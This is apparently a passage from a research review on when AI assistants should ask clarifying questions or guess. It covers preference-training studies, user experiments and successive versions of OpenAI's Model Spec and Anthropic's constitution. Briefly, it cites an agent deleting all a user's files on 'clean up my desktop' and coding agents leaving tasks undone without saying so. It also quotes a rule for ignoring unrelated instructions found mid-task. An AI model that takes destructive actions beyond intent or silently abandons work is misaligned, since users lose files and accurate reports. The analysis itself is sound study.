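To find the cause, the researchers trained another model, Mistral 7B, and tested ten saved copies from each stage. Imitating written conversations had no measurable effect, but the longer preference training went on, the less often the model asked or acknowledged at the points where a human had done so. There was no clear change in how often it asked clarifying questions overall. They made up 0.5% of its messages before preference training and 0.9% after it, a difference within the margin of error. In the Llama models trained on the mix of human preferences that included OpenAssistant's, the frequency of the three acts fell by an average of 7% or 12%, depending on the training algorithm.

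UltraFeedback, the preference dataset for Mistral, shows a mild penalty for questions. A question appeared in 13.8% of the preferred replies and 18.4% of the rejected ones. If questions occur independently in the two replies of a pair, a reply with a question would be preferred to one without about 42% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.34 against the question. These figures are poor evidence about human raters, because an AI judge supplied the labels and the count includes closing offers such as "Would you like an example?"

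### Judging the outcome instead of the reply

In 2024, Zhang, Knox and Choi tested their proposal to judge a clarifying question by the answer it leads to. They trained three small models and evaluated them on 1,960 AmbigQA questions, 1,172 of them ambiguous, with GPT-4 simulating the users. The table gives F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds.

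| Model's behavior and training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, no preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, trained on a single-reply reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, trained on outcomes | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses, no preference training | 21.3 | 28.2 | 20.3 |
| Chooses, trained on outcomes | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

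Among the models that always ask, training on outcomes beat training on single replies by 4 to 6 points. This supports the rating-format explanation, but format wasn't the only difference, because the outcome labels relied on known correct answers, which the reward model didn't have. The comparison also concerns only which question to ask, since these models ask every time. The study didn't include a model trained on single-reply judgments to choose between asking and answering.

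The simulated users may have made clarifying questions look better than they are. GPT-4 had the right answer when it replied as the user, and although the researchers threw out replies that contained the answer, a reply could still hint at it. Asking a clarifying question raised Llama 2's score even on unambiguous questions, from 25.4 to 38.3. Zhang, Knox and Choi conclude that clarifying questions can help a model recover the right answer in general, but hints in the replies may also explain the gain.

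The models that could choose whether to ask a clarifying question improved without learning much about ambiguity. The Llama 2 version's decisions matched human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, against 52.1% for random decisions that asked clarifying questions equally often. It did somewhat better (61.9% against 55.4%) at recognizing clear questions that it could answer correctly.

### What human raters disagree about

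*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined real raters' judgments in two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each compared by four raters, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each compared by three to five. Excluding pairs where no rater had more than a slight preference, raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

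The researchers read samples of these disagreements and assigned causes, often several to one case. An underspecified prompt contributed to 20% of the MultiPref sample and 22% of the HelpSteer2 sample. In one case, a user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a kind of database). One response described its own robustness, and the other displayed a command line and waited for input. Multiplying these percentages by each dataset's overall rate of disagreement suggests that unclear prompts led to disagreement in about 8% of all MultiPref pairs and 5% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Length was a more common cause, contributing to 38% and 44% of the samples. A prompt that every rater misread in the same way wouldn't appear in these figures.

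The standard reward models in this study scored the two responses about as far apart on disputed pairs as on pairs where raters agreed, even when the training data included every rater's vote and not just the majority's. In theory, a reward model that learns from a split vote should give the two responses similar scores. Presumably these models didn't because a reward model is trained on each pair so few times that it scores the pair mostly by its resemblance to others. When the researchers used a small gap in scores to detect disputed pairs, these models did slightly worse than chance. An alternative that predicts a range of scores for each response did better, scoring 0.62 on MultiPref, where chance is 0.5 and perfect detection is 1. An assistant trained with a standard reward model can therefore learn to commit to one reading of a request just as firmly when raters were split as when they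 agreed.

One AI judge picked a winner about as often when raters had disagreed about a MultiPref pair (74%) as when they had agreed (73%). On a separate set of underspecified prompts, an AI judge gave responses that covered several readings an average of 8.48 out of 10, and those that asked for clarification 6.94. These averages cover different responses, so the ones that asked for clarification may also have been worse in other ways. In WildBench, a benchmark made from real user prompts, the researchers found six unclear prompts where one model had asked for clarification, and the response that asked lost in five of them. If each result were a coin toss, five or more losses would occur about 11% of the time, so this is weak evidence on its own.

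### Giving raters the missing context

Raters who judge responses to an underspecified prompt have to guess the user's context. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when raters are given that context. They collected 1,881 queries that three AI models all classified as needing more context, such as "Is coffee good for you?", and generated an average of nine follow-up questions for each. For the coffee question, the context might be that the user has hypertension.

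People then compared responses from three pairs of models, giving 2,700 ratings in total. Some evaluators saw only the query. Others also saw the context, which the models had not had when writing their responses. In a third condition, both the evaluators and the models had the context. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won by the first and second model in each pair, and the rest were ties.

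| Models and evaluators | Nobody has context | Evaluators only | Evaluators and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, people | 40, 49 | 41, 51 | 53, 33 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, AI judges | 39, 53 | 54, 46 | 68, 32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, people | 59, 38 | 46, 36 | 56, 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, AI judges | 47, 47 | 45, 55 | 75, 24 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large, people | 39, 54 | 37, 50 | 49, 34 |
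| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large, AI judges | 55, 39 | 47, 53 | 64, 36 |

Giving context only to the evaluators never changed which model people preferred, though it changed the AI judges' preference in all three pairs. People's preference reversed only when the models had the context too, and then in two of the three pairs. This may be because, without context, both models guessed at a generic user, so knowing the real user gave people little reason to prefer either guess. Context helps when the model can use it, and a clarifying question is one way for the model to get it. But none of the responses was meant to be a clarifying question, so the experiment doesn't show how raters would have judged one.

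Context also raised agreement among human raters, measured as the share who sided with the majority. Agreement was 66 to 71% without context and 3 to 9 percentage points higher with it, although only the largest increase was statistically significant. Three people choosing between two responses at random would average 75%, but raters could also call a tie, which lowers that baseline, so their agreement without context was probably not far above chance. With context, fewer of the raters' reasons concerned style.

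### Rewards that look several turns ahead

The best test of the rating format is an experiment by Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with a reward that depends on the conversation after a reply:

value of a reply = average over simulated continuations of (task success − length penalty + engagement score)

The researchers then varied how many later turns the reward counted. With no later turns, the reward had the same components but covered only the reply, much as ordinary comparisons do. On a document-editing task, counting later turns produced better documents, shorter conversations and more interaction than any of the rewards that covered only the reply. Counting two later turns gave a good balance between these gains and the computation needed to simulate the turns.

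In one of their examples, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One response writes the code immediately and adds steps the user didn't request, such as removing common words. The other asks about the user's preferences first. An AI judge that rated immediate helpfulness preferred the code. A reward for task success gave both responses zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. When the scoring looked ahead to the rest of the conversation, the question scored much higher than the code.

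In this experiment, the format alone changed what the model learned, which shows that a single-reply format can suppress questions. But GPT-4o-mini played the users and an AI judge supplied the engagement score, so the result doesn't show that the format had this effect among the people who rated for OpenAI or Meta.

Wu and colleagues also had 201 people on Mechanical Turk write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with one of three assistants: plain Llama, Llama with a prompt that encouraged questions, or the trained model. Compared with plain Llama, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. One participant liked its questions for "making you think of things you never thought of", while another complained of having to repeat information. The trained model also made more suggestions, so these gains can't be attributed to its questions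 alone.

### What happens after a wrong guess

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to label messages from WildChat and Bing Chat, two collections of real users' chats with OpenAI models. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns, compared with 3% in MultiWOZ, where a person played the assistant. After a WildChat user corrected or rephrased something, the chance that they would have to do so again in their next turn rose from 12% to 30%.

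The comparison with people does not clearly show that the models should have asked more questions. The paper describes models as three times less likely than humans to clarify, but the humans in that comparison are the users. Assistants clarified in 2% of turns both in the model logs and in MultiWOZ, where the assistants were human. The models gave more than the user had reasonably requested in 45% of turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. These comparisons are rough because the datasets contain different tasks.

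The same researchers built a benchmark of 1,740 WildChat prompts. Models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded correctly to 96% of the prompts that needed no question, but to only 2% of those that called for a clarifying or follow-up question. Llama 3.1 8B's overall score rose to 54% when a separate model predicted trouble and added an instruction to ask, while the other models averaged 23%. However, the benchmark infers the need for a question from what users did next, which doesn't prove that a question would have helped.

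The harm from a wrong guess depends partly on whether the model recovers when the user corrects it. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) found that models often failed to recover. They broke 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, performance fell by an average of 39%. When the models got all the pieces at once as a list, they performed at 95% of their original level, so the rewording accounted for little of the drop. The models tended to attempt a full answer too early and then rely on it even after the user had supplied details that contradicted it.

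Reasoning models did no better. In a smaller test with two OpenAI models, even splitting an instruction into two pieces caused the problem. But the simulated user revealed the details whether or not the model asked, so the experiment measures the harm of guessing early but not the benefit of asking. The best models tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old.

### Newer models and agents

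Newer models do ask clarifying questions, at least when they work as agents. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports tests with increasingly vague instructions for deploying and running software. As the instructions became vaguer, the share of runs in which Claude Haiku asked the user a question rose from 30% to 34% and then 63%, before falling to 50% at the vaguest level. When an agent stopped without acting, it almost always either asked a question or left the task undone without saying so, rather than refusing.

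The software around the model also mattered. Codex-5.1-mini asked clarifying questions about three times as often in OpenAI's own Codex program as in OpenCode, an alternative. The researchers suspect that the Codex program makes asking easier by offering it as an explicit action. The model had the same training in both programs, so its raters' guidelines and rating format cannot explain the difference.

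Asking at the right moment is still difficult. *CONTRA* (2026) tested coding agents built on models including GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Methods that left the decision to the model often failed to ask necessary questions. An older method, which asks whenever several draft programs behave differently, asked many unnecessary ones. The new method, which filters candidate questions, outperformed both.

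Models can learn to judge better when to ask clarifying questions. An agent from *CLEAT* (2026), trained to estimate the value of asking a question, asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly decided whether to ask on 84% of all instructions, vague or clear. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model matched GPT-5 on software tasks while asking 41% fewer questions. Its training rewarded questions that affect the result and that a user can realistically answer.

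Some benchmarks explicitly instruct models to ask for clarification. *ClarEval* (2026) tells agents to ask when a coding task is ambiguous, and *SWE-Clar* (2026) requires them to clarify critical details with a simulated client before building anything. Results under such instructions show how well a model asks, but are limited evidence of whether it would have asked unprompted.

### Whether users dislike questions

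Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested clarifying questions on 180 people in *Is That Clear?*. Each person worked through three everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip to New York. Half got an answer at once, and the other half first answered two clarifying questions with two options each. The researchers had prepared the answers in advance and put an error in two of the three. For example, one plan for installing a smart lock took two weeks when the user needed it done within one.

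People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, which is evidence against a general dislike of questions. They were also less careful, spending an average of 55 seconds reading each answer, versus 81 seconds in the other group.

| Answers accepted unchanged | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 46% | 60% |
| Correct | 61% | 76% |
| With an error | 39% | 52% |

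Acceptance rose by 15 points for correct answers and 13 for faulty ones, so people didn't become noticeably worse at telling the two apart. People in the group that answered questions accepted 60% of faulty answers when the error was in a part that a question had covered and 43% when it was elsewhere.

Part of the higher acceptance probably came from better answers. People who were asked questions got answers that followed their stated preferences, while the other group got one of the options at random. The researchers had also screened the questions for relevance and made them quick to answer. The result therefore shows that people like being asked a couple of good questions, but it doesn't show how they feel about poor ones.

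It also suggests a problem with judging questions by their outcome. Raters who see only the question may give it too little credit, but those who see the whole exchange may give it too much if answering a question makes people less critical of the next reply. Zhang, Knox and Choi's simulated users couldn't show this effect because the researchers checked each final answer against a known correct one, and human ratings would need a similar check.

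### Which experiments tell the explanations apart

| Explanation | Closest test | Result | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline | None with human raters | None | Whether different wording changes their choices |
| Single-reply format | Wu and colleagues, varying how far the reward looks ahead | Looking ahead favors useful questions | Whether human raters respond in the same way |
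| Users' dislike | Zheng and colleagues, with and without questions | Users were more satisfied with questions | How users react to poor or frequent questions |

The format explanation has the best support, though mostly from simulations. A general dislike of questions is the least likely of the three explanations, since people in both user studies preferred the assistant that asked questions. The guideline explanation is untested, because no experiment here compared human raters' choices under two versions of a guideline.

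The explanations can also work together. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes several ways rating conditions can distort judgments. Raters may interpret an abstract word such as "helpful" differently, rely on superficial features when short of time, or have to pick a winner when they aren't sure. A vague guideline leaves more room for each problem. A single-reply format might do less harm if raters were told plainly that a clarifying question counts as help.

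Some of the habit of answering without asking questions may form before raters are involved. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues point out that models without instruction training already tend to follow instructions, probably because their training data contains so many texts in which someone does. In the conversations the 2023 study used for imitation, only 12% of samples contained any question from the assistant.

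### When a good guess serves users better

If most requests are clear, an assistant that asks too readily wastes more time than it saves. Wu and colleagues' user study compared plain Llama, Llama prompted to ask questions, and a trained model. People spent 10.4% less time with the trained model than with plain Llama and 15.6% less than with the prompted version, so they took about 6% longer with the prompted version than with plain Llama. One participant said the assistant "asked me the same questions over and over".

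Similarly, in the 2023 study, prompting GPT-3.5 to ask more questions raised the share of its messages with a follow-up question from 11% to 42%, compared with 28% for human supporters, but its clarifying questions still didn't come where people had asked theirs. Among newer models, Ta and colleagues found that K2-Think V2 identified what users wanted fairly often but took so many turns that its overall score was strongly negative. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, followed closely by GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning mode.

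Even a model with good training can ask too much. Wu and colleagues tested theirs on Abg-CoQA, a set of ambiguous and clear questions. It asked about 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16% for plain Llama, but it answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, compared with 90%. If p is the share of requests that are ambiguous, the two models choose correctly this often:

trained model: 0.53p + 0.72(1 − p)

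plain Llama: 0.16p + 0.90(1 − p)

The trained model makes the right choice about whether to ask more often than plain Llama only if more than about a third of requests are ambiguous. OpenAI's raters labeled about 8% of reward model prompts as ambiguous, and at that rate the trained model chooses correctly 71% of the time and plain Llama 84%. These figures weight needless and missed questions equally. For the trained model to do better at 8%, a missed question would have to count nearly six times as much as a needless one, which is plausible for an agent that buys tickets but not for a trivia question. The researchers trained the model on coding, not on this kind of question, so it could probably do better with more relevant training.

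Guesses don't serve everyone equally well, though. Malaviya and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how well GPT-4o's default answers suited different groups of people. It rated the answers higher for people from Western cultures, people with middle or high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults. On a small sample, human ratings agreed moderately with Gemini's on culture and age but only weakly on income. If the pattern holds, guessing can look good on average while tending to fail the same people each time.

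## Guidelines since 2024: behavior specifications, rubrics and AI judges

Since 2024, OpenAI has published its rules on unclear requests in the Model Spec, a behavior specification. Such a document describes what a model should do, whereas a rater guideline describes how to score an answer. The difference matters when several responses are acceptable. A specification can allow an assistant either to ask which MasterChef Junior the user means or to give both dates, and the assistant only has to do one. A rater comparing the two responses has to know which is better, and sometimes by how much.

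### The first draft, May 2024

OpenAI at first planned to use one document for both purposes. In the first draft, the *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), OpenAI said it intended to use the document "as guidelines for researchers and data labelers" who create data for RLHF. It had not yet used the draft in that form, but had based parts of it on documentation from its earlier RLHF work, so some of the wording may come from older rater instructions. OpenAI was also developing techniques for models to learn directly from the text.

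OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing the Model Spec*, lists "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" as a default behavior. Under the draft spec, the model should ask when a user is present and the request is markedly unclear, a threshold close to InstructGPT's "too confusing". Another default is to support the different needs of chat and of programs that call the model. A program usually can't answer a question, so a clarifying question that suits chat could break an application.

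### Try first, then say what is missing

OpenAI (2025) released a new version of the Model Spec on February 12, 2025. Its overview describes training models to follow the Spec's principles and no longer mentions labelers.

One passage covers requests with no instruction, such as an error message that a user pastes in hoping for an explanation. The assistant should try to work out what the user wants. If that remains unclear, it should give "a robust answer or a safe guess if it can", stating assumptions and asking questions as appropriate. OpenAI doesn't define either term. A robust answer is presumably one that holds under several readings, such as one that gives both MasterChef Junior dates, and a safe guess is presumably one that does little harm if wrong.

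A separate section on assumptions and questions lists four things the assistant can do, in any combination: ask for details, state or confirm an assumption, answer on the most likely reading, or suggest what information would improve the answer. The assistant should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking. OpenAI warns that trivial questions waste the user's time and attention, and that it may be better to make an assumption the user can correct. Wrong assumptions can be much worse, for example if the assistant sends a text meant for the user's spouse to an ex.

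By default, the assistant should "take a stab at fulfilling the request" and tell the user what information would help. The exceptions are when the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious, when it is completely unclear what the user wants, and when the task is too difficult to complete reasonably with the information available. Only the second exception resembles InstructGPT's clause. "Book a flight to London", which that clause didn't cover, clearly falls under the first.

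OpenAI illustrates the section with pairs of good and bad responses:

| Request | Response OpenAI accepts | Response OpenAI rejects |
|---|---|---|
| A Valentine's Day card for the user's husband | Ask about the tone and any special memories | A generic card with a blank for his name |
| Popular colleges in Rochester | List colleges in Rochester, New York, and invite a correction | Ask whether the user means New York or Minnesota |
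| The roster of the Giants | Ask which of three teams, or use a remembered preference | Give the San Francisco roster without any context |
| Python code to translate into JavaScript, with only code as output | Assume the Node.js environment and note this in a code comment | Ask which environment will run the code |
| What the pills in a blurry photo are for | Ask for the name of the medication | Guess ibuprofen, or simply decline |

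"Rochester" and "the Giants" can each mean several things, but OpenAI wants the assistant to guess which Rochester a user means and not to guess which Giants. It gives no probabilities, but the earlier calculation suggests a reason. As before, k is the penalty for having to correct a wrong guess, and c is the penalty for asking. Asking is better only if c is less than k times the chance of a wrong guess. If k is 0.25 and 85% of users mean Rochester, New York, asking is better only if c is below about 0.04. If only 45% of users mean the most popular Giants team, the limit is about 0.14. With c at 0.1, the assistant should guess about Rochester and ask about the Giants.

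OpenAI counts the rejected Giants answer as a violation even though it names the San Francisco team, which could let a New York fan spot the mistake. OpenAI's heading for the example calls for a clarifying question or a comprehensive answer. It is unclear whether adding "let me know if you meant another team" would be enough.

The Valentine's card is harder to reconcile with the default. The request is clear, a poor card does almost no harm, and a model can easily write one. OpenAI rejects a completely generic card because it "would not really advance the conversation". Perhaps the request falls under the exception for difficulty, since nobody can write a personal card without personal details. The rejected card already has a blank for the husband's name, so leaving a blank doesn't always make a draft useful. It probably would in the reply to the colleague who offers Tuesday or Thursday,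 because that email lacks only the day.

### How binding the instruction to ask is

Each part of the Spec has an authority level, which determines who can override it. OpenAI gives the section on assumptions and questions the level it calls "guideline" (unrelated to rater guidelines). Context can override rules at this level without an explicit instruction. In the JavaScript example, the developer's demand for only code is enough to rule out a question. The passage about working out the user's intent has the highest level, which neither users nor developers can override. An application can therefore change how readily the assistant asks questions much more easily than it can change the aim of understanding the user.

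The next section of the February version, on uncertainty, comes closer to scoring because it ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Ranking a confident right answer above a hedged one discourages the kind of hedging that InstructGPT showed about the cannonball and the pumpkin. LAION's rule similarly places an admission of ignorance between a correct and an incorrect reply.

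This ranking doesn't settle how to handle ambiguous requests. It doesn't list clarifying questions, and if a rater treats one as "no answer", it ranks below every right answer and above every wrong one. The American MasterChef Junior date could be either a confident right answer or a confident wrong one, depending on the user. To choose between giving the date and asking the question, a rater would need to know how much better each of the five outcomes is than the next, and a ranking gives only their order.

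The Spec has a firm rule for one kind of ambiguity. If a request has an acceptable reading and an unacceptable one, the assistant should assume the best and not judge the user. In OpenAI's example, a user types "legal insider trading". The accepted response explains how company insiders can lawfully trade their own company's stock, and the rejected one refuses to discuss it. Meta had told Llama 2-Chat to resolve doubt the other way. Under OpenAI's rule, an assistant that recognizes "Christmas crack" as a candy should just give the recipe.

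### "Clean up my desktop"

A wrong answer in a chat usually wastes some of the user's time, but an agent (a model that takes actions such as sending emails or changing files) can do irreversible damage. In its February 2025 overview of risks, OpenAI gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To avoid this, the assistant should consider which actions depend heavily on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions as appropriate.

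A calculation shows how much the threshold moves. Suppose a job done correctly is worth 1, asking costs 0.1, and the assistant is 95% sure which files the user wants to get rid of. If a mistake destroys files the user needs, the loss might be 20. Going ahead then costs 0.05 × 20 = 1 on average, ten times as much as asking. But if the assistant moves the files to a folder from which the user can restore them, a mistake might cost only 0.25, and going ahead costs about 0.01. In general, asking is better when

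chance of a mistake > cost of asking / loss from a mistake

The limit is 0.5% (0.1/20) for deletion and 40% (0.1/0.25) for moving files. The request is equally unclear in both cases, so the limits differ only because the stakes do.

The October 27, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* has detailed rules for unclear requests. Under these rules, a model acting as an agent should "err on the side of caution" when the user's goals or values are unclear, and minimize the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding.

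OpenAI applies this to a user who wants the assistant to unsubscribe from newsletters they don't read and delete promotional emails from the last six months. The accepted response proposes to show the user a list before unsubscribing and to archive the promotional emails instead of deleting them, then asks whether that sounds right. The list lets the user catch mistakes beforehand, and archiving makes any remaining mistakes reversible. The drawback is that the user asked quite plainly for deletion and now has to approve something else.

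The October version also changes how the assistant should handle possible mistakes in the user's message, such as a forgotten "not". It should lean toward asking before it takes any potentially costly action. InstructGPT's raters were to reward an answer to the question the user meant to ask. The two rules are compatible because InstructGPT's concerns answers and the October version's concerns actions. If a user asks for a draft reply and writes "say yes to Thusday", the assistant can still assume Thursday without asking. It should check if it is about to send the reply and book a nonrefundable train ticket.

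### One question for a whole task

An agent that stops at every gap would be useless for long tasks, and OpenAI accepts that the agent must fill in some details itself. The October 2025 version therefore requires a "scope of autonomy", a shared understanding of which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (such as spending money) and when it must pause for clarification or approval. A good scope settles the uncertainties that matter most and avoids unnecessary interruptions, both at the start and later.

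In the example, a user planning a business trip gives the dates, the departure airport and the part of London where they need a hotel, and tells the assistant to book everything through a saved travel account. Before booking anything, the assistant lists what it plans to do. It states its assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights, proposes a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour limit, and asks for corrections. The user can approve the whole list with one word, which takes less effort than answering separate questions about flights, hotels and money.

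This resembles the choice between asking and guessing, but for a whole task. If each question carries a penalty of 0.05, asking about ten details one by one carries a total penalty of 0.5. If reading a list of ten assumptions carries a penalty of 0.15, the list is better unless the user misses wrong assumptions often enough to add an average penalty of 0.35 or more. OpenAI raises a related concern that repeatedly asking users to confirm trivial actions could train them to approve everything automatically. Zheng and colleagues' experiment suggests that this concern is reasonable, since people who had answered clarifying questions accepted more faulty answers afterward.

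When an agent can't resolve the uncertainty, OpenAI says it should make reasonable assumptions, choose something acceptable "across plausible scenarios" and avoid significant risks that the user hasn't approved. LAION had a similar test for written replies, which could not conflict with another interpretation. OpenAI's test is more practical because the word "plausible" allows the agent to ignore far-fetched readings.

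The clearest set of thresholds concerns instructions that the agent finds while working, such as a comment in a code file. OpenAI sorts these into four cases:

| Instruction found during the task | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| Clearly unrelated to the task | Ignore it |
| Clearly intended, and low risk | Follow it |
| Possibly intended, with potentially serious side effects | Ask for clarification |
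| Anything else | Make a best guess, and state the assumption and uncertainty prominently |

The agent should ask the user only when it is unsure and the consequences are serious. If it is unsure but the consequences are not serious, it should go ahead and tell the user what it assumed.

In ordinary conversation, the October version encourages the assistant to guess more. It says the assistant should generally assume that users have the goals and preferences of "an average, reasonable human being, avoiding unnecessary or trivial clarifying questions". The corresponding section in February had no such sentence. This saves time for most gaps in a request, but the user may not resemble the average person. InstructGPT's rater guidelines included a clause about international users to correct for one such default, and Malaviya and colleagues' results suggest that default answers suit some groups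 better than others.

### The 2026 versions

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 18, 2026 update to its guidance that clarifies how assistants should handle questions with false or unsupported premises. The update also removed outdated guidance for models that predate reasoning and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

A larger revision followed on October 29. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. OpenAI organized the new version around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection, "consider context carefully", covers how models should use conversations, memories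 and other evidence to work out what people want.

Context can make a clarifying question unnecessary, as the remembered preference does in the Giants example. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the spec has several new pages on using such context. The model should use what it knows about the user, but it should not overgeneralize from that knowledge, let it override details of the request, or reveal private information. Where possible, it should work the information in silently or naturally.

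The advice to use remembered preferences silently conflicts somewhat with stating assumptions. Mentioning a preference is clutter when it is right, but if it no longer applies, perhaps because the earlier question was for a friend, the user gets a wrong answer with no sign of where it came from. Naming the team in the answer ("the San Francisco Giants' roster is...") at least shows which reading the assistant chose.

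Under the new text, as Mowshowitz summarizes it, a model facing an ambiguous request should cover all the possibilities if it can, and seek clarification or offer a safer alternative as needed. The model should also check with users when it expects that they might not endorse their request on reflection. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user might later regret. The model can raise the point, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". This is a new reason to ask, because the request is clear and the doubt is about whether the user will later wish the email had not been sent.

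The October 2026 version also moves the section on controlling side effects from the highest authority level to the user level, so a user can explicitly override it. For example, a user tired of approving lists could tell an agent to delete old promotional emails without checking. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but mentions an assessment by Claude Opus that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do.

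Mowshowitz finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have answers that several considerations already support, so they don't show a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. This would be a loss for unclear requests, because most of the information about the threshold is in the examples, and the 2025 text would be much vaguer without the ones about Rochester and the Giants.

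### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's equivalent is the constitution for its assistant Claude, which the company published in a new version in January 2026. It relies less on rules than OpenAI's Spec does. Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's principles and rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks OpenAI's latest revision increased the difference.

Anthropic asks Claude to balance several things in being helpful, including interpreting instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally", attending to underlying goals and unstated standards, and respecting people's right to make their own decisions. An assistant is too literal if it gives one synonym for "happy" to a user who wanted a few to choose from, and too liberal if it rewrites an essay's argument when the user wanted smoother sentences. The phrase leaves the point between these errors to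 judgment, so two careful readers could still disagree about the email to the colleague.

Anthropic gives more specific guidance on long autonomous tasks. Waiting for a human can take a lot of time, so Claude should look for ways to reduce the delay, such as posing a question while it continues with other work, or making its choices clear and reversible. A pause for confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action. This closely matches OpenAI's rules on side effects, which also call for more checking and less guessing when a mistake would be hard to reverse.

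Anthropic has also described how Claude uses the constitution to produce several kinds of training data, including conversations in which the constitution is relevant, responses that fit it, and rankings of possible responses. These rankings serve the same purpose as the ones human raters made for InstructGPT. To produce them, Claude must use a general description of good behavior to judge which of two answers is better. Anthropic's account does not cover how Claude weighs a clarifying question against a reasonable guess.

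### From a specification to a score

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 25, 2026) describes the Spec as "an interface, not an implementation." The Spec covers the behavior OpenAI wants but leaves out most of how OpenAI produces it, since training methods may change while the goal stays the same. Its main readers are people, including OpenAI's own staff. The company uses it as a shared reference for training and evaluation, but the post doesn't explain how a passage in the Spec becomes an instruction to a rater.

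The post does explain why OpenAI writes explicit rules for cases that a capable model might work out alone. An assistant can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction, and it rarely knows the user's full situation, intent or plans for the answer. Even if it could find the right behavior with enough thought, a written rule makes its responses more consistent across similar prompts. OpenAI also wants the rules to be precise enough that one reader can write an answer to a realistic prompt and another can tell whether that answer follows the rules.

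That standard is enough to separate acceptable responses from unacceptable ones. Each example in the Spec supplies something like a comparison, because the accepted response should score higher than the rejected one. For Rochester, a reward model trained on the pair would learn to score the New York list above the question. In the Giants example, a question and a comprehensive answer are both acceptable, and neither is ranked above the other. A few examples in the 2025 text have a middle category, "minor issues", for instance when an assistant reports that it couldn't solve a hard math problem, but the examples about ambiguous requests use only the two extremes.

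OpenAI has published more about measuring finished models. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), published on the same day in March, presented a set of tests for how well models follow the Spec. Guo and Wolfe turned the Spec's statements into scored rubrics, or lists of criteria for an answer, had the model GPT-5 Thinking grade the responses, and checked the grading against human labels. A rubric written for one prompt can settle what the general rule leaves open, for example by deducting points if the model asks a clarifying question about Rochester.

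The tests are meant to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples. This is a sensible way to find gross failures, but a few prompts can't show where a model switches from guessing to asking. Finding that point would require a series of similar requests with gradually less certain meanings or higher stakes. OpenAI reports that compliance has broadly improved over time, and notes that measuring older models against newer rules slightly exaggerates the improvement.

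The models also don't fully follow the Spec, and OpenAI gives several reasons. It usually writes the Spec up to three months ahead of the models' current behavior, so training may not have caught up. Training can also accidentally teach something that conflicts with the Spec, and it can't cover every situation. A model may give the right responses in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. If raters still prefer direct answers when they compare single replies, as in the experiments described earlier, training on their preferences could accidentally teach models to go against the Spec, though OpenAI doesn't discuss that possibility.

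### Grades for helpfulness

Some developers have published their scoring rules. In HelpSteer2 (2024), the chipmaker NVIDIA had raters grade each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A response gets a 4 for helpfulness if it fully matches the spirit of the request, a 2 if it is partly helpful but misses the user's overall goal in some way, and a 0 if it misses the essence of what the user wanted.

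These descriptions reward correct inference of intent. A clarifying question hasn't met the user's goal yet, so a strict rater might give it a 2, while one who considers it a necessary first step might give it a 3. Suppose again that 60% of raters have the American MasterChef Junior in mind and 40% the British one. If an answer with the American show's date gets a 4 from the first group and a 0 from the second, it averages 2.4. That is higher than the clarifying question's score if raters give the question a 2, but lower if they give it a 3.

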